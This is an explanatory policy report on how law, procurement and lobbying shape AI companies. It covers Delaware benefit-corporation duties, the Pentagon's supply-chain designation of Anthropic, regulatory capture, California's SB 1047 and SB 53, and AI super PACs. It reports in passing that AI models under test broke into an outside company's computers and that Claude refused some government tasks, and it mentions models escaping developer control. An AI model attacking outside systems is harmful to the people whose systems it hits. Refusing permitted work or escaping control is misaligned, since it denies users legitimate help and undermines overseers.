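OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their charters. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. They must also report to shareholders on the benefit at least every two years.

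The people affected can't enforce the balancing duty, which limits its use as a remedy for externalities. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't sue OpenAI's directors for failing to consider its interests. Only shareholders can sue over the duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company. At a $1 trillion valuation, that is $20 billion in shares. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares would be enough, so a listing would make such suits much easier to bring.

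Winning such a case would still be hard. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board that discussed the risks of a test and went ahead would usually be protected. Shareholders could also sue if they thought the board gave too much weight to the public. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware go further than ordinary law by excluding shareholders' financial interests from its safety decisions.

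Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter if the company abuses it. But OpenAI has little reason to expect her to try to shut it down, because hundreds of millions of people use its product.

### How far can general laws go?

Most of these cases began after something had gone wrong, but attorneys general can sometimes act earlier. In November 2026, 42 of them objected to Character.AI's plan to sell its users' private chats in bankruptcy. They said it lacked safeguards for the people behind 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They could object in advance because the company had to announce the sale and get a court's permission, but no one has to announce a risky experiment inside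 a laboratory.

Lawsuits can also take far longer to resolve than companies take to replace their models. Santa Clara County and other local governments in California began suing paint makers over lead in 2000, eventually relying on public nuisance law. The last companies didn't settle until 2019, when they agreed to pay $305 million.

Broad laws can cover dangers legislators didn't foresee, but they give companies little guidance. No consumer law specifies how securely a developer must isolate a test environment. Courts also disagree about what nuisance law covers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law shouldn't cover the sale of a lawful product. California has a better argument against OpenAI than Oklahoma had against Johnson & Johnson, because OpenAI was running the experiment that attacked an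 outside party's computers. But no court has yet applied nuisance law to an AI test like this one.

Politics can influence which companies the government pursues. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, 20 days before an election in which six of them were choosing an attorney general. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, as were all 15 who signed the August letter. Democrats pursue these cases too, including Bonta and Jennings. Ambitious prosecutors of either party will still prefer cases with a famous company and a sympathetic victim, which may leave less visible dangers unexamined.

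Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and by late October it was the only company whose executives the FTC had confirmed it was calling to testify. Anthropic had quarreled with the Trump administration over military use of its models. The break-ins by those models also gave the FTC an ordinary reason to investigate. President Trump removed both Democratic commissioners from the FTC in March 2025, which weakened one safeguard against politically motivated investigations.

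Like SB 53's penalties, deception law can encourage companies to promise less. Suppose that promising to monitor every test would bring a developer $30 million in extra profit, before the $20 million cost of monitoring. The developer gains $10 million if it keeps the promise. If it breaks the promise, it gains $30 million minus the expected penalty, so an expected penalty above $20 million makes keeping the promise more profitable. But if monitoring costs $40 million, keeping the promise loses $10 million. With an expected penalty above $30 million, breaking it loses money too, so the developer does best to promise nothing and skip the monitoring, which is honest but doesn't make its tests any safer.

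SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and business customers often want written assurances, so developers can't always stay silent. They can still be vague, though, which is why Bonta's nuisance claim is important. A win on that claim would mean a developer can't avoid liability by deleting its safety promises. If he wins only on deception, company lawyers will probably advise making fewer of them.

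## What can the government obtain as a customer?

A developer can avoid a deception case by promising less, but it then loses any customer who won't buy without the promise. Governments can use procurement to ask for things that no law requires, such as a safety test, a limit on how the company uses their data, or fewer restrictions on what a model will do. The company can refuse, but it would lose the sale.

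A company that breaks a condition in its government contract can lose the contract and do badly in later bids. Eligibility rules affect a company earlier, because it must meet them before it can sell to the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it to support top-secret projects. The government's decisions can also influence other buyers. A hospital that can't test a model itself may trust one that the government uses, and a bank may drop a supplier that the government has called a risk.

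None of this needs a new statute, so it can happen quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, issued an AI contract clause at the start of October 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause would take effect on October 19. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September.

### What buyers must ask for

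The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, wrote the main federal rules in 2025. In April it told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission, to make sure they could move their data to another supplier, and to prefer American AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about benefits, agencies must also test the system in advance, assess its effects and keep human oversight. Agencies run these checks themselves, and their chief AI officers can waive some of them.

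President Trump then ordered agencies not to buy "woke AI", and OMB turned the order into purchasing rules. Its December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write two principles into their contracts for language models. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool.

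A vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guidance, and a way for users to complain, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default (Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). OMB told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights (Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025)). The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory across the department in May.

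The agency mostly reads what the vendor wrote and waits for its own staff to report bad answers. That can work for a false statement about chemistry, but it works much less well for neutrality, because a Democratic official and a Republican one may find the same answer biased in opposite directions. A company can't know in advance which answers an official will object to, so its safest course is to train the model to give answers the current administration likes.

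The Financial Times reported that the first draft of GSA's clause, in March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still objecting in August to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased" principles. GSA made some of the changes companies wanted and issued the clause as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

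California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell to the state, and state officials assess the risk before signing a contract. In March 2026 Governor Newsom told officials to design certifications in which vendors would explain how they prevent illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Vendors would be describing their own practices, but they could lose the contract if they lied. With a particular company in mind, Newsom also told the state's information security chief to review any federal decision to label a company a supply chain risk, so that California could keep buying from that company if the state disagreed.

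### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the documents, and Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

The military was already using Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding that they should. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for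 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, even though the supply chain designation would label Anthropic a danger to national security.

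Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

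Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, using two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic is the first American company known to have been designated under either law. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, found only one earlier public use, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported ties to Russia.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because Congress assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

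| | Judge Lin, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Military procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **What counts as a risk** | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| **Why the department acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
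| **Outcome** | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it.

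The appeals court's majority also considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. At least one set of refusals occurred because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which didn't suit its work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

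Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). She thought Congress meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is serious for the whole industry because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the government could probably apply the label to any of them.

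On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch.

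The designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them, but contractors can still use Claude for their other business. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that government lawyers had already retreated in court from Hegseth's broader boycott. Judge Lin blocked both that boycott and Trump's government-wide ban. No court has ordered the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

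### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a program's funding, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier set its own limits, commanders would have to plan operations around several companies' policies, which could change. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use, but an official planning the next operation might still worry. The appeals court's majority cited the possibility that a model could shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting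 of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of Claude, which it said couldn't reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer that expects its product to fail in some use has good reason not to sell it for that use. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and a model could combine scattered records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic also had no veto in practice, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and would have had to trust the department to keep to the terms. It offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

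"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government has a lot of control over what is lawful. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a department directive that the department's leaders can rewrite. Legislation would be a better way to settle the two questions Anthropic raised than a contract or a directive. Until Congress settles them, the department has a strong claim to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and even Judge Lin said it was free to do that. It has a much weaker claim to punish the supplier that refused, since it can protect its operations by buying elsewhere.

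### What does exclusion cost?

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is at most 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which the company said in February 2026 was running at $14 billion a year. The imaginary company with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn $100 million in about 18 hours.

Exclusion can cost a company far more than the lost contract. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it had reason not to understate them because it was seeking a court order, but the government didn't offer evidence against them.

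The next table shows how the imaginary company's loss might grow as the exclusion widens. The numbers are invented, except those in the first row. Each row includes the losses above it.

| What the company loses | Annual revenue lost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Its defense contract | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Contractors' military work | $500 million | 1% |
| All other federal work | $1 billion | 2% |
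| All other sales to defense contractors | $5 billion | 10% |

The last row corresponds to what Hegseth announced in February. The amount is more than three times the AI Act's maximum fine for this company, which is $1.5 billion. It would also start at once and recur every year, while a fine might arrive years later.

Suppose accepting the government's terms would cost the company $400 million a year because some customers and researchers would leave. If refusing meant losing only its $100 million contract, the company would refuse. But if refusing brings a one-in-ten chance of the widest exclusion, the expected loss from refusing is $590 million (a 90% chance of losing $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $5 billion). A company that considered only money would then accept.

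Anthropic refused anyway, saying the restrictions were essential to its founding purpose. It may also have expected a court to block the broadest measures, as Judge Lin did within a month. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, but Judge Lin attributed the limited damage to her injunction. The department didn't get the contract term it wanted from Anthropic, though other developers saw what could happen to a company that refused.

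### Cheap AI and few suppliers

A customer has less power over a supplier it can't easily replace. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude by then. Getting that far had taken slightly longer than the 180 days the department had allowed. Michael said users preferred the newer OpenAI models and found xAI's much faster, but he had led the fight with Anthropic and was unlikely to say otherwise.

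Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026, weeks after Hegseth had called the company a security risk, White House officials were discussing its new Mythos model with Amodei, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly started using it. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, which makes it hard for the government to give up.

Civilian agencies got AI for almost nothing. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer to all three branches of government. Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. These prices save taxpayers money, but an agency that pays $1 can't put much pressure on a company by threatening to stop paying. The company is investing in future sales. If 100,000 employees came to depend on a tool and the price rose to $20 a month each, the government would have to pay $24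 million a year or retrain them on another tool. OMB's rule on moving data to another supplier makes switching easier, but employees would still have to change their habits.

A government that uses several suppliers can more credibly threaten to leave one of them. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available. If all four had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them, or settle for a weaker model.

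### Do contract conditions last?

The best evidence on whether buying power changes companies comes from hiring. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors to take active steps toward equal employment, and the rules that followed covered all of a large contractor's employees, even those who never worked on a government contract. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller used annual staffing reports from 1978 to 2004 to compare how the Black share of employees changed at workplaces that became subject to the rules at different times.

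Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its workforce had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or four more people in a workplace of 500. The share kept growing at a similar pace even after the company stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that this was partly because the rules had led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and they had no reason to drop a better method when a contract ended. Companies that chose to seek government work may have differed from others in ways the data don't show, but such differences less obviously explain why the growth continued after they stopped being contractors.

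An AI contract could have a similar lasting effect if it required the developer to build something useful, such as a secure test environment or a team that evaluates models. CAISI's voluntary tests depend on the developer's agreement, but a government buyer could make testing a condition of sale. However, a developer can make a separate product for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave everyone else's version unchanged. The hiring rules avoided this problem by covering the whole company. Compliance was also easier to check because officials could count employees, and there is no similar count for a model's safety.

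The government of the day can use its buying power for whatever it wants. The Trump administration has used it to demand both "unbiased" models and fewer limits on surveillance, while California is using it to ask for civil rights protections. A future president could require every vendor to pass an independent safety audit, and the next one could cancel the requirement. Trump cancelled the hiring rules this way in January 2025, when he revoked Johnson's order after 59 years and told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs.

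## How do AI companies shape the rules that bind them?

The General Services Administration rewrote parts of its AI contract clause after vendors objected to the first draft. The vendors may have found real mistakes, or the agency may have given in to companies it was supposed to bargain with, and comparing the drafts is not enough to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to most AI rules, because the companies that know the technology best also have the most to lose from strict rules.

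Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulation that covers it away from the public interest and toward its own. People often use the term for any decision that pleased a company, which makes it almost useless as an accusation.

### How an industry can capture its regulator

In a classic 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry", a line that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in its discussion of technology companies. He reasoned that a rule can bring large gains to a few companies while spreading the cost thinly over everyone else. In an invented example, weakening a safety rule would save five AI companies $100 million each and cost 100 million households $8 each. The public would lose $800 million, while the companies would gain $500 million. Each company could still sensibly spend tens of millions of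 dollars lobbying for the change, but hardly any household would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $8.

Stigler was thinking mainly of rules, such as licenses, that protect existing companies from new competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which an industry gets rules weakened or persuades officials not to enforce them.

Companies can also influence officials through information. If only the developer knows how its model behaves, officials have to rely on the developer's account when they decide what to regulate. The law professor Wendy Wagner described another form of this influence in 2010, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that few people outside the industry have the resources to follow the argument.

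Officials sometimes come to see things as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and he used it to help explain why American financial regulators trusted the banks before the 2008 crisis. Nobody has to pay or threaten an official who already agrees, so this kind of influence is very hard to prove.

### What would prove capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people diagnose capture far too easily. They set out three things that an accuser should show:

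- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted;
- that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

A company that asks for a weak rule and gets it has not necessarily captured lawmakers. They might have chosen the same rule anyway, or the weaker rule might have been better for the public. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does some good but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule.

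The test is hard to meet, which favors the companies. Lobbyists rarely write down what they achieved, and lawmakers seldom admit that a donor changed their minds, so an accusation may be true even if the accuser can't meet the test.

### What two studies of AI policy found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies influence American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with congressional staff, academics and experts at advocacy groups and policy institutes. They showed the interviewees a table of possible methods of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

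| Method of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

A company sets the agenda when it gets officials to discuss the questions it prefers. One expert said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more facts than anyone else, and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another said politicians liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

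Most of these experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about companies getting weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep competitors out. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness. The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is therefore hard to apply, because people who disagree about what the public interest requires won't agree on whether policy has moved away from it.

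Wei and colleagues didn't pick their experts at random, and they contacted nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before AI money entered American elections on a large scale, and donations came up as important in only four of them.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The researchers' own discussion group had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 came from Reuters and appeared around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 examples in 89 of the articles.

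This count is a poor guide to how much capture there is. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the group collected but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on who chose the articles. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing laws, hyping a product and complaining about unfair rules. These may be bad behavior, but a company doesn't change copyright law by ignoring it. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but acknowledge that they did not measure its extent or its effect on regulation.

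Neither study measures how often a company's influence changed an outcome. Research on other industries has come closer. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies changed their final rules toward what businesses wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted. This may be because businesses sent better comments, and the study couldn't determine which changes were good for the public.

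### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anyone can compare the texts of California's two frontier AI bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
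| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No such duty |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

If the computing for a model cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

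Anthropic wrote to the California legislature in July 2024, offering to support an AI safety bill if lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency and stopped the state from suing before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should punish bad outcomes and let companies work out how to avoid them. In August, lawmakers removed the agency and limited such lawsuits, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

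OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said Congress should make the rules instead of the states. Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded. That was a fair point, and the legislature narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

Many others joined the industry in opposing the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had founded an AI startup. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it, as did Elon Musk, whose own company it would have covered.

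After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice. Their group produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which favored transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. The 2025 bill had included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the law after technology industry lobbying, though the timing alone doesn't show that lobbying was the cause.

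Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' intentions are clear because they stated them in letters. Whether policy moved toward the industry depends on the starting point. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but California had no frontier AI law before SB 53, so companies ended up with more duties than they had in 2024. It's also hard to show that the public interest required SB 1047, since independent experts had recommended something closer to SB 53.

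However, SB 53 doesn't address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, because it has the same limit. Opposition from the state's most important industry would explain the change between the bills better than that complaint does, although Newsom may also have decided that a modest law was safer while nobody knew what worked.

The audits are the strongest example of a public loss. The expert report supported outside checks, the bill included them, and Illinois lawmakers considered them workable enough to enact in 2026. But it isn't clear whose objection led to their removal in California, so even this example doesn't fully meet the last part of the test.

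The changes mattered in the summer of 2026. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm. This would have applied even if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. OpenAI could still have argued that the Hugging Face attack raised no such risk, but it would have had a harder time than it did under SB 53.

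### The bill Anthropic wrote

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Companies often give lawmakers draft text, but the public seldom reads it before a lawmaker adopts it.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

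The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency and leave the company to challenge the order afterward. If the court took four weeks to rule, the imaginary company whose new model earns about $100 million a week could lose $400 million in sales, even if the court decided that the model was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the company would keep selling during those four weeks, and the public would bear the risk if the model was dangerous.

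*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft's rules for courts and evaluators. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The developers they judged could also pay them, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

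Anthropic's draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state rules on frontier AI disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same state laws, but it would let a federal official set and update standards.

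Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had made openly since June and called them "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI systems that do AI research.

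Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved, since one judge had found that the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk to punish it for public criticism. A rule that makes officials prove their case would protect every developer from such retaliation. But letting evaluators certify themselves and barring Commerce from ever setting a standard would mostly spare developers trouble, and fear of a vindictive official doesn't explain either term.

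The draft shows a company that publicly supports regulation privately proposing weaker rules than those in the bill already before Congress. Wei and colleagues had noted this pattern across the industry two years earlier. The draft also shows how useful publication can be, because outside lawyers found the main problems within days. It isn't a case of capture, since Congress hadn't passed it.

### Lobbyists and election money

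The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures Wei and colleagues took from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023.

The companies' reported spending on federal lobbying was small at first but grew quickly. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent more than $24 million, though much of that went to issues other than AI. These totals exclude most of the activities that experts described to Wei and colleagues, such as research grants, advertising and work in the states.

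Election spending soon far exceeded these amounts. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks.

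| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Light regulation and one national set of rules | Stronger safeguards |
| **Major donors** | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million |
| **New York's 12th District** | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

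Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to a network of super PACs that wants stricter AI rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates, on the other side, had more money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April they said they had raised more than $140 million. But by late June, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million, while groups opposing strict rules had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) found.

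Bores, a New York legislator, co-authored the RAISE Act, and AI super PACs spent almost 30% of all their congressional race money on his primary. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8.1 million probably did little to change how the district's next representative will vote on AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

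Both networks could claim success in the primaries. After the New York vote, CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still waiting for their elections. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Such records show little about a network's influence if its candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

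In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network supported them, so voters may have been rejecting the party more than its donors. That night voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

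Even if he is right about elections, the money may have influenced the rules. A donation to a safe candidate can't change who wins, but it may get the donor a meeting later. A legislator who watched Bores face $8.1 million in hostile spending might also decide not to regulate AI, and nobody can count the bills that lawmakers never introduced. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million left, so it can make the same threat again.

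Voters can't easily judge such spending if they don't know who is behind it. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### People who change sides

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and a critic of large technology companies. After leaving office, he became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral, and lobbied for looser rules for models like Mistral's in the EU's AI Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers of such models should mostly regulate themselves. The final Act gave the industry only part of what it wanted, imposing binding duties on these developers with some relief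 for open models.

People move between government and the AI industry in both directions. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's AI adviser that year under ethics waivers that let him keep some of his technology investments. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then led AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

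Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of such movement in the articles they examined: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, an official still held a stake in a company while in office. A current stake creates a more direct conflict of interest than a past job does, because the official's decisions can raise its value.

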